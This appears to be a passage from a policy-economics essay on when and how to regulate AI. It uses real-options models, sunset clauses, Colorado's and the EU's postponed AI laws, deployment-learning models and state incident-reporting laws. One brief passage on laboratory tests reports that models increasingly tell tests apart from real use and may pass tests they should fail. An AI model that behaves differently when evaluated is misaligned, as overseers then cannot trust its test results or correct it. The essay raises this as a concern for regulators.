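Pindyck added repeal to his example of a $2 billion rule that a government can adopt now or in ten years. If damage falls to $10 a ton, a government that adopted the rule early can repeal it and recover a fraction φ of the $2 billion. But the factories then resume emitting and cause $1.25 billion in harm, so repeal is worthwhile only if φ is above 1.25 / 2, or 62.5%. Below that, the option to repeal has no value and the government should still wait.

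With φ at 0.9 and β at 0.6703, the comparison becomes

Opportunity cost of acting now = 2 × [1 − ½ × (1 + 0.9) × 0.6703] = $0.726 billion

Opportunity benefit of acting now = 2.5 × (1 − 0.6703) = $0.824 billion

If the rule can be repealed, acting now is better than waiting by $98 million, whereas waiting was better by $87 million when the rule was permanent. Repeal lowers both the cost and the benefit of acting now. The refund cuts the cost by about $0.60 billion. The benefit falls because a government that acted early would also let mild pollution resume, but it falls by only $0.42 billion.

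Adopting the rule now and waiting are equally good when φ is 75.4%. If φ is between 62.5% and 75.4%, a government that already has the rule should repeal it on good news, but waiting would have been better than adopting it.

Pindyck then replaced $10 and $30 with $0 and $40. If the pollutant proves harmless, repeal is worthwhile however small the share of the cost it recovers (φ), yet φ must still reach 75.4% to justify acting early. At a φ of 10%, waiting is better by $438 million. The 75.4% threshold is the same in both versions because, once repeal is worth using, a government that acts early and one that waits end up with the same policy after either kind of news. They differ only in the first ten years, when the first loses interest on the cost and whatever part repeal doesn't recover, while the second bears the pollution.

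### The recoverable share in the timing condition

Repeal matters more when the danger may not exist at all, because dropping a rule against an imaginary danger does no harm. A legislature that acts now pays K. With probability 1 − p it learns at the later date that the danger isn't real, repeals the rule and recovers φK. So

Net cost of acting now = K[1 − β(1 − p)φ]

Acting now is better if its expected cost is less than that of waiting, βp(1 − q)K + pqL. With the same numbers as before (K = 1, L = 1,000, p = 2%, β = 0.95), the break-even probability of early harm falls quickly as φ rises.

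| Recoverable share (φ) | Net cost of acting now | Acting now is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 2.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.25% |

Even full recovery leaves a small reason to wait, because the legislature loses the interest on K.

The table assumes that the legislature always repeals a rule it no longer needs. If the chance of repeal is only one in three, a φ of 0.9 has the same effect as a φ of 0.3, and the break-even q goes back up to 3.5%. An advocate who says "we can always repeal it" is therefore making a claim about how legislatures behave as well as how the money is spent.

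### Tightening in steps

A legislature can also start with part of a rule. In the paper that gave the $32 trigger, Pindyck considers a government that can cut emissions ton by ton, whenever it likes, but can never reverse a cut. The first ton costs $5,000 to cut, and each further ton costs a little more, up to $8,300 for the last. Each ton is then a separate option with its own trigger, and the multiplier γ / (γ − 1) applies to each.

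A government that can tighten a rule in steps can start earlier than one that can act only once. Suppose damage per ton has no trend and moves by about 4.5% in a typical year. A standard cost-benefit test would approve the first cut at $12 per ton. A government that can act only once, but can choose the size of the cut, should wait until damage reaches $17 per ton and then cut emissions by 63%. By Pindyck's formulas, a government that can act in steps should start at about $14, and by $17 it will have cut emissions by about a third.

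Uncertainty makes the first step smaller. If damage is $20 and certain to stay there, the government should eliminate all emissions at once. If damage moves by 5% in a typical year, it should first cut emissions by about 60%. At 10%, the first cut should be about 26%, and at 15%, the government should not start yet. Pindyck's own simulation, in which damage tends to rise by 1% a year, shows the same pattern. Without uncertainty, the government immediately cuts emissions from 300,000 tons a year to about 70,000. With more uncertainty, the first cut is smaller, and average emissions are still higher twenty years later.

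This result depends on each step being useful by itself. Partial emissions cuts prevent a proportional share of the harm, but partial security measures may do nothing to stop someone from stealing a dangerous model. A modest first step makes sense for a rule whose parts work separately, such as a duty to report incidents.

Each step is also politically difficult. Pindyck doubted that governments could adjust policy continuously, since it is hard to adopt a new policy or change an existing one. Sims and Finnoff likewise list political inflexibility, along with sunk costs, as something that makes policy irreversible. A legislature can avoid some of this difficulty by voting for several steps at once. For example, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions requires the attorney general to give companies 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible, before suing. That requirement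 ends in 2030, so enforcement will tighten without another vote. But a legislature that fixes a schedule in advance must amend it to respond to new information.

### Expiry dates

Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Baugus and Bose (2015) report in *Sunset Legislation in the States* that the interval varies widely in American states. Sunset clauses are popular with people who want governments to experiment, but Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found little empirical research on them.

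The available evidence suggests that expiry dates often fail to produce a real decision. Around 2000, more than a hundred American tax provisions were due to expire, compared with fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s. They included some of the largest tax cuts in the country's history, and *Lasting Legislation* recounts that Congress renewed important ones when they came up at the end of 2010. One reason for the expiry dates was unrelated to learning, since a temporary tax cut appears cheaper under congressional budget rules.

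A study of American states from 1963 to 2022 is more encouraging. The Cicero Institute's *New Research*, a summary of work by the institute's own Ryan Quandt, reports that the study separates agency sunsets, sunsets for individual rules and sunsets run by the executive. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, agency sunsets had the most consistent gains. Sunsets for individual rules helped only if legislators actually reviewed the rules and a rule lapsed unless someone acted. Expiry dates became symbolic when the threat of expiry was not credible.

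For catastrophic risks, that threat is dangerous because the legislature may fail to act when the date comes, whatever the evidence shows. In the main example, letting a needed rule lapse has an expected loss of about 20, because there is a 2% chance of losing nearly 1,000. Letting an unneeded rule continue has an expected loss of only about 0.8, even if φ is 0.9. If both mistakes are equally likely, the expected loss is more than twenty times as large for a rule that expires by default as for one that continues by default. A compulsory review that leaves the rule in force until legislators vote to drop it would be safer, though it might be easier to ignore. The comparison reverses for expensive rules that prevent only modest harm.

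In *Temporary Legislation*, which studies laws passed after the September 11 attacks, Gersen concludes that temporary laws have a potential "political dark side" but should be the normal choice in certain well-defined areas.

### AI laws changed before they applied

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, aimed at discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on revisions in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session they only postponed the law to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

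Legislators then replaced the law within two weeks. Senators introduced the new bill on 1 May, both chambers passed it by large majorities, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Its main duties are narrower and start on 1 January 2027. That date still stood in late November, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described the 2024 law as "never implemented".

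The European Union has also postponed part of its AI Act. The Act includes duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and safety-critical products such as medical devices. Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline, moved them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were late, which threatened to raise the cost of complying. The duties for the most advanced models stayed in force, and the same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

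The European Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once it confirmed that standards were ready, subject to a final deadline. The Council and Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's version was closer to the policy an option model implies, because the start date would have depended on new information about the standards. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but legislators may have to vote again if the standards are delayed further.

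These cases weaken the claim that regulation never goes away, but in both, legislators acted before the duties applied, when no regulator had enforced them and few people relied on them. By contrast, Pindyck's example of a policy that is hard to undo, the US Clean Air Act, has been in force for decades. The AI cases therefore provide little evidence about how easily a legislature could repeal an audit requirement after five years of audits.

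The Colorado and EU cases also don't fit the model, in which a government repeals a rule because it has learned that the danger is small. Colorado could not have learned this from a law that never applied, and the EU postponed its duties because it wasn't ready to enforce them. A legislature that drops rules for such reasons may also drop a rule against a real danger.

Companies could not recover what they had already spent when the law changed. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, advises companies that prepared for the 2024 law to check whether their compliance programmes need updating. Some of that work, such as an inventory of the AI systems a company uses, probably remains useful, but work on duties that no longer exist is lost. So φ differed between companies and was highest for those that had done nothing to prepare.

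### If companies expect repeal

This suggests an objection to reversible rules. Companies may not comply with a rule they expect to disappear, in which case the legislature may get neither the protection nor the evidence it wanted. Pindyck accepts that firms would delay some spending until they knew whether the rule would survive, but says this simply makes φ larger. That accounts for the cost but not for the pollution that continues while firms wait.

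Whether the objection succeeds depends on what companies put off. In Pindyck's example, with φ at 0.9, if a fifth of the firms do nothing for ten years, they spend nothing and prevent no pollution. The advantage of acting now then shrinks from $98 million to about $78 million, but it is still better than waiting. If instead every firm spends the full amount, mostly on paperwork, and an eighth of the pollution continues, the benefit of acting now falls just below its cost, and the government should wait.

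The catastrophe example is less sensitive to compliance. If companies bear the full cost but the rule prevents only half of the early harm, the break-even q rises from 0.7% to 1.4%. Compliance would have to fall to about 15% before the break-even q reached 4.9%, its value for a permanent rule with full compliance.

Repeated postponement probably makes the problem worse. A company that ignored Colorado's 2024 law until May 2026 saved money. While the EU's delay was pending, the CADE Project asked in *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* whether regulators would pursue violations that legislators might soon excuse. Colorado's attorney general has kept the 2027 date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated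 Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

Frontier developers already do some of what safety laws require, and they would probably keep testing their models even if they expected a law to lapse. Expecting repeal is more likely to weaken compliance with duties that need new spending, such as the annual audits in Illinois. A developer that expects the state to drop the audit requirement before 2028 has little reason to prepare for an audit during 2027.

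## Learning by waiting and learning by deployment

In most of the calculations so far, information arrives with time, whether or not people use the technology. The biologists survey the valley whether or not anybody starts a dam, and Pindyck's government finds out what a ton of pollution does by letting ten years pass. This is learning by waiting. In learning by deployment, information arrives only because people use the technology. Much of what anyone knows about AI was learned this way, by releasing models and watching what happened.

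A rule that slows the release of AI models gives up some benefits. If the danger becomes clear with time alone, the rule doesn't delay learning about it, but if the danger becomes clear only through use, the rule also delays the evidence that would show whether the rule was needed.

Economic models of AI adoption lead to conflicting recommendations depending on whether they assume that society learns by waiting or by deployment. The models address how fast a society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful, not when to pass a law, but a law that delays release is one way to slow adoption.

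### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors already using the technology cannot switch back and keep doing damage. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has a fixed chance of arriving each year, so every year without one makes society a little more confident that the technology is safe.

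A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. When the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > p × λ × η × [O / (r − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N / (r − g_N)]

N and O are what the sector would produce this year with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The chance that a disaster is coming is p, and if one is coming, λ is its yearly chance of arriving. The chance that the sector cannot switch back is η, the interest rate is r, and δ is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N. Inside the brackets, the left-hand term is the present value of the old-technology output that a sector unable to switch back loses permanently. The right-hand term is the present value of the damage that sector does beyond what it produces.

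In their numerical example, p starts at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because p also covers lesser misuses. A disaster that is coming has a 5% chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the sector. The interest rate is 4% and the old technology grows at 2%. Both technologies start out equally productive, so nobody should switch at first.

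Take year 30, with a new technology that grows at 2.6%. It now produces about 20% more than the old one, and thirty quiet years have lowered p to about 5%. A sector whose damage would be twice its output gains 0.197 by switching, measured against an old output of 1, and its expected loss is 0.179. It should switch. If the damage would be three times its output, the expected loss is 0.292 and it should wait. The same calculation for every sector gives this path:

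| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming (p) | Sectors using the new technology if it grows at 2.6% | Sectors using it if it grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because the least dangerous sectors can go ahead while society learns, and it speeds up as confidence grows. Unregulated firms would move faster because they bear only part of the damage. If firms counted only the square root of the damage, measured as a multiple of their output (so that four times output counted as two), all sectors would have switched after about 31 years in the slower case and 40 in the faster one, instead of 43 and 59.

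Surprisingly, in the last two columns, the faster-growing technology is ahead until about year 22 and then falls behind. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so damage grows as fast as output. A yearly loss of $1 has a present value of about $71 if it grows at 2.6%, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also come mostly in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little of them.

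The claim that faster progress calls for slower adoption is less robust than the case for gradual adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the claim fails in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. It also depends on an interest rate barely above the technology's growth rate. At an interest rate of 6%, with everything else unchanged, the faster technology should reach every sector after about 24 years and the slower one after about 31.

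In this model, society learns only from the absence of a disaster, and it learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. They leave learning through early adoption for later work.

### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2025), *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes that change and finds that learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. The conference manuscript, Gans (2024), sets out a two-period model in which a planner chooses x, the share of full use to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, x is also the probability that the planner finds out before the second period. Allowing half of full use therefore gives the planner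 a 50% chance of discovering a real danger, and allowing no use gives no chance.

Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit (b) of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage (d) of 4 per period. The chance that AI is harmful (p) is 20%, and the discount factor (β) is 0.9. Full use is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period on average, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI fully.

If the planner can reverse adoption, full use is clearly best. It earns 0.2 now and settles the question. In the second period the planner keeps AI if it is safe, which has an 80% chance, and drops it otherwise:

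Value of full use = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.92

A planner who allowed no use in the first period would learn nothing before the second, and would get only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

If adoption is irreversible, whatever share the planner allows now must continue even if AI proves harmful. The value becomes

V(x) = 0.2 × (x + 0.9) + 0.54 × x × (1 − x)

The second part is the value of learning. Finding the danger has a probability proportional to x, but the discovery helps only in the share 1 − x that the planner has not yet committed. The 0.54 is 0.9 × 0.2 × 3: the discount factor, the chance of harm, and the net loss that the planner avoids. V is highest at

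x = ½ + (b − pd) / [2βp(d − b)] = ½ + 0.2 / 1.08 = 68.5%

At that share V is 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full use. Irreversibility makes the planner hold back about a third of the economy.

With the same payoffs and no learning, the planner should adopt only if the probability of harm, p, is below b/d, or 25%. With learning and reversible adoption, full use is best up to (1 + β)b / (d + βb), or 38.8%, and no use is best above that. With learning and irreversible adoption, full use is best up to b / [d + β(d − b)], or 14.9%, and partial use is best between 14.9% and about 28.6%.

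Some formulas in the 2024 manuscript do not follow from its payoffs. Its formula for the reversible-adoption cut-off gives 61%, but full use at that point would lose about 1.1. Its formula for partial adoption gives 94%, but the correct figure is 68.5%. The manuscript's main conclusions hold with the corrected figures.

Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, where tests reveal harm at a rate that does not depend on use. The next table applies both kinds of learning to the example and shows the best first-period use for a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20%, and for one who puts it at 27% and would not deploy if there were nothing to learn. In the example, lab tests would catch half of all real dangers.

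| What reveals harm | Can society reverse adoption? | Best use now if p = 20% | Best use now if p = 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Use | No | 68.5% | 44.5% |
| Laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

Two planners who agree on the benefits, damage and odds can therefore recommend anything from a complete halt to full release. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his article for general readers, Gans shows that when only real use reveals harm, "the precautionary argument is turned on its head". This fits the row with reversible adoption. When adoption is irreversible, the more optimistic planner should still go slower than one who expected to learn nothing.

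In the two-period model with reversible adoption, learning raises the highest acceptable probability of harm by a factor of at most 1 + β, here 1.9. If the damage were 1,000 times the benefit, the limit would rise from 0.1% to about 0.19%. A planner who could use what was learned for longer would accept more risk. But if the harm is an engineered pandemic, a planner who learns by deployment would learn of the danger from the pandemic itself.

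*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for business readers, gives milder advice than Gans's formal model. It recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. The model gives this little support, because in it an experiment on 1% of the economy would find a real danger only 1% of the time. Small experiments are attractive if the first few users reveal most of what there is to learn.

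### Testing on a few users first

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that a developer can release an algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited number of people, and that the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first testers and more slowly afterwards. In one version of their formula, a test with a quarter of the people needed to guarantee an answer has a 50% chance of producing one. Under these assumptions, some testing is always worthwhile when the expected harm of full release exceeds its benefit. The best number of testers increases with the future value of the information and decreases with the immediate harm from testing on each additional person.

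They propose a two-step rule. The regulator first decides whether the algorithm can go straight to the public or must undergo a limited test. After the test, the regulator approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

Guerreiro and colleagues explain why economists' usual remedy, a tax equal to the harm, fails here. They assume that developers are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society. An optimistic developer who must pay for any harm expects to pay little and releases too much. A regulator could instead charge for the harm it expects, with a surcharge for optimists, but then developers would pretend to be pessimists. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability does better when developers know much more than regulators and both sides broadly agree about the risks.

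They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company choosing this kind of test without a law requiring it. The release shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product to learn more. But a company that selects which organisations get access can learn what the model does in skilled hands, and much less about what people it would have turned away might do with it.

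Their result also depends on being able to withdraw the product. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the future has no weight (β = 0), and conclude that the regulator should allow algorithms with a positive expected value and forbid the rest. That conclusion goes too far, because a test on a few people may be irreversible for them and still inform the decision about everyone else. This is why the planner in Gans's model chose 68.5% rather than all or nothing.

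### A limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company scales up a technology over time and cannot scale it back down. Both the scale and the passage of time produce information, and some facts may emerge only after the technology has been in wide use for long enough. The company cares less about harm than society does, or more about gains. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know what additional information the company has.

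They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows and expects to learn, and forbids the company from going further. Below the limit, the company pays no tax and can scale as it likes. The limit rises when the regulator's own evidence improves.

A small example with a single date shows why the limit works. Suppose a model at modest scale brings society a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 4 if it is harmful. At large scale, the benefit is 1.5 and the loss is 10. If the regulator puts the chance of harm at 10%, modest scale is worth 0.5 on average and large scale 0.35. The company bears only a quarter of any harm, so it values modest scale at 0.8 and large scale at 1.1 and would choose large scale. The regulator therefore caps it at modest scale.

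Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that guarantees society the highest average payoff whatever the company knows. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case nobody can do better than 0.5, so no rule can guarantee more.

The cap guarantees society an average of at least 0.5. Society gets 0.5 on average if the company always goes up to the cap. The company stops short only when the news is bad enough to deter it even though it bears just a quarter of the harm, and society then gains more from stopping than the company does. In this example, the company abandons the model once it puts the chance of harm above 50%, while society would want it to stop above 20%. The company will sometimes continue when it shouldn't, for instance after learning that the chance is 30%, but the regulator's 10% estimate already averages over such cases.

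The cap that provides this guarantee can also reduce the benefit to society. If the company privately learns that the chance of harm is only 2%, large-scale deployment would be worth 1.27 to society and modest-scale deployment 0.90, so the cap would lose society 0.37. The regulator would allow the larger scale only once its own estimate of the chance of harm fell below about 7.7%. With several decision dates, the limit would also depend on what the regulator expected to learn before the next one.

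The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains what can go wrong without a hard limit. It describes "weak optimism", in which a developer sees no disaster, grows slightly more hopeful and continues, although society would stop if it held the same belief. Under a simple tax on development, this can repeat until the expected loss to society has no bound. The paper proposes a fixed fee with a hard quota that the regulator moves only when its own beliefs change.

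Other rules can match the guarantee of 0.5. The regulator could, for example, pay the company 0.3 for going all the way up to the limit. A company that learned the chance of harm was 60% would otherwise expect to lose 0.2 and would stop. With the payment it expects to gain 0.1, so it goes ahead, and society loses 2 on average. The worst-case guarantee is still 0.5, because a company that always goes up to the limit delivers that. But a regulator free to reconsider would cancel the payment, since some companies with bad news would then stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, then among the rules with the best guarantee, only the plain limit never gives a regulator such a reason to replace it.

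This matters because the laws in Colorado and the EU changed before they took effect. However, the theorem covers only a regulator that wants the best outcome for society and responds to evidence, so it doesn't apply to a legislature that postpones a limit because its agencies aren't ready or companies object.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that governments should limit AI now. In hindsight, they judge the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems to have been premature, because scaling has since taught people a lot without causing significant harm. That is a fair account of ordinary harms, but a quiet period gives much weaker evidence about a rare catastrophe, as the earlier calculation showed.

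### Can anyone undo a release?

The economic models differ about reversibility partly because some AI deployments are easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict, change or withdraw it within hours. Once the company has published the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies other people hold. A law that covers "deployment" in general applies to both cases, although in Gans's model a planner who put the chance of harm at 35% would choose full use if society could reverse it and no use if it couldn't.

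Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo all the effects of its use. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to roll back tools such as ChatGPT even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a withdrawn algorithm has no further effect, which is too optimistic both for this case and for a model that has already helped someone design a weapon.

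In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, if the chance of getting stuck (η) were 10% instead of 50%, every sector should have the slower-growing technology after about 22 years instead of 43, and the faster-growing one after about 34 instead of 59. A rule that keeps models under their developers' control could therefore justify faster adoption of everything else, though debates about AI rules tend to present such restrictions only as slowing adoption.

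### Do laboratory tests reveal real harms?

Gans argues that laboratory tests work when a product behaves in the world as it did in the laboratory. Societies already rely on such tests for drugs and building materials. Tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test can show that a model writes good essays, but not whether students will stop learning to write or teachers will find better ways to teach. Many effects on jobs, news and fraud are harms of this sort, which fit the assumption that only use reveals them.

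For the dangers that frontier AI safety frameworks cover, however, testing can replace much of the learning that would otherwise come from deployment. Tests on AISI's simulated networks and the laboratory trial with novices produced evidence about these dangers without a real attack or a released pathogen. This is fortunate, because learning about them through deployment would risk more harm than society could accept.

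Tests of this kind measure what a model can do, not how much harm it will cause. Bengio and colleagues also find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This is more troubling, because a model that behaves differently under test can pass a test it should fail.

Weak laboratory tests weaken the case for waiting for their results. In the example with irreversible adoption and a 20% chance of harm, the planner should wait if the tests would catch more than 37% of real dangers. If they would catch fewer, waiting teaches too little to justify the lost benefits, and the planner should adopt AI fully at once. Weak tests strengthen the case for caution only if they also make the planner think that harm is more likely, or if the harm is large enough to rule out adoption without good evidence.

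The speed of learning about frontier AI depends on how many evaluators there are, how much money they have, and whether developers give them access to unreleased models, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman treat it as a fixed feature of the technology. A pause in which nobody evaluated models would teach society almost nothing.

### Does the regulator see what the company sees?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and in Gans's, everyone shares the same beliefs. This is false for frontier AI. A developer can test a model for months before anyone outside the company knows it exists. It also sees how customers use the model, which is most of the information that deployment produces. Legislators may therefore learn very little from deployment, even when the company learns a great deal.

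Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this, which is the main strength of their model. The limit protects society without requiring the company to reveal anything. It still does so if competition pushes every company to the limit regardless of what it has privately learned. Society then gets the outcome the regulator's own choice would have produced, but it loses the benefit of companies stopping early on bad news.

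Their assumption that the company always knows at least as much as the regulator is less secure. A government body that tests models from several developers may find a weakness that one of them missed, and security agencies may know about would-be attackers. The regulator can make the assumption true by telling the company what it knows, unless that information is secret.

A regulator that limits scale also needs a way to measure it. Existing laws decide which models they cover by the computing power used in training, and a cap could use the same measure. But training compute would be a poor guide to danger if developers found ways to make models more capable without more training. A cap on the number of users would not restrict a model that the company uses only internally.

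The guarantee depends on the regulator's knowledge. In the example, a regulator that learned nothing would keep its estimate at 10% and hold the company at modest scale indefinitely, however many tests the company had passed. A regulator that started out too optimistic, at 5%, would allow the large scale immediately and could not correct the mistake, because the company can't scale back down. Duties to report test results and incidents matter for both errors, because the regulator can change the limit only on evidence it receives.

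## Disclosure and incident reporting as a way to buy information

A legislature that isn't ready to limit AI can pass a small rule, mainly to inform its decision about a larger one. A transparency duty requires a developer to publish information such as its safety framework. A reporting duty requires it to tell a government office, in confidence, about things such as test results or accidents. Neither stops a company from releasing a model, so the immediate burden is small and the legislature can still choose the larger rule later.

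American law on frontier AI has mostly relied on disclosure and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a free-market think tank's report on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the claims, and lawmakers use the results to write later laws.

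### Winter and Bullock's argument

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), by two legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest case for starting with information. Its argument has four premises. First, AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows what that AI will be able to do, how dangerous it will be or how best to manage it. Third, governments will have to oversee it to some degree because it will have military uses. Fourth, they will need years to build the capacity to do so.

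Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress regulated home copying of digital music, and the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost at once. But Winter and Bullock don't recommend simply waiting either, because they think a government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and draft workable powers. A government that prepares nothing may therefore lose the option to regulate later. In Pindyck's model, by contrast, a government that waits ten years can adopt the rule as competently as it could today.

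They propose building the capacity to regulate while regulating little. Governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models themselves and hire better people. They think companies would hardly notice the cost. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

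Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on these preparations because the stakes are so high. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth many times its cost. This step in their argument is weaker, because very high stakes can settle a decision without any further information.

### When reports are worth having

Suppose that, in the earlier catastrophe example with p at 2% and K at 1, companies' reports would raise an alarm in 80% of cases where there is a real danger and in 10% of cases where there is none. The harm can come only after the legislature has seen the reports and decided, and there is no discounting.

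The chance of an alarm is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.4%. Most alarms are false, so an alarm raises the probability that the danger is real only from 2% to 14%. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 0.45%.

If L is 40, the expected loss is 0.8. That is less than the cost of the rule, so a legislature without reports does nothing. A legislature with reports adopts the rule after an alarm, when the expected loss is 5.6, and does nothing after silence, when it is 0.18. Its expected cost is the price of the rule whenever there is an alarm, plus the loss from dangers that the reports missed:

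0.114 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.274

The reports are therefore worth 0.8 − 0.274, or about 0.53, which is half the cost of the rule itself.

If L is 1,000, the expected loss is 20 and the legislature should adopt the rule without reports. Even after silence, the expected loss would be about 4.5, well above K, so the legislature would adopt the rule whatever the reports contained. The reports are therefore worth nothing. They would have to catch more than 95.6% of real dangers before silence could justify dropping the rule.

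| Loss (L) | Best choice without reports | After an alarm | After silence | Value of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No rule | No rule | No rule | 0 |
| 10 | No rule | Rule | No rule | 0.05 |
| 40 | No rule | Rule | No rule | 0.53 |
| 50 | Either | Rule | No rule | 0.69 |
| 100 | Rule | Rule | No rule | 0.49 |
| 200 | Rule | Rule | No rule | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | Rule | Rule | Rule | 0 |

Reports are worth most to a legislature that is undecided. Larger stakes raise the reports' value until the legislature becomes undecided, then lower it. This is the problem with Winter and Bullock's case for almost unlimited spending. Greater doubt about the danger can offset larger stakes. With stakes L of 1,000, a legislature that put the probability of danger p at 0.1% would also be undecided, and the same reports would be worth 0.70 to it.

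The reports are also worth less if harm can occur before they arrive. If a tenth of real dangers caused harm first, the reports would be worth about 0.46 with L at 40 and 0.33 with L at 100.

The zero in the bottom row also depends on treating the rule as a yes-or-no choice. A legislature that is going to regulate anyway can use reports to write a better rule, as Winter and Bullock point out. Suppose a rule written without reports would prevent half of a loss of 1,000, and one written with them would prevent 60%. The improvement is worth 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2, or twice what the rule costs. For the largest dangers, reporting is therefore better used alongside a rule than in place of one.

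### What the laws require

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the text at Counsel Stack, a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public can also file reports. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the attorney general can enforce the law (McGuireWoods 2025), and the penalties also cover false or misleading statements.

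New York's RAISE Act asks for the same four items, but sooner, according to IRMI. A developer has to report once it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's version, which gave companies 15 days and covered only definite incidents. The act also creates an office that developers fund through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Penalties rise for repeated violations, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

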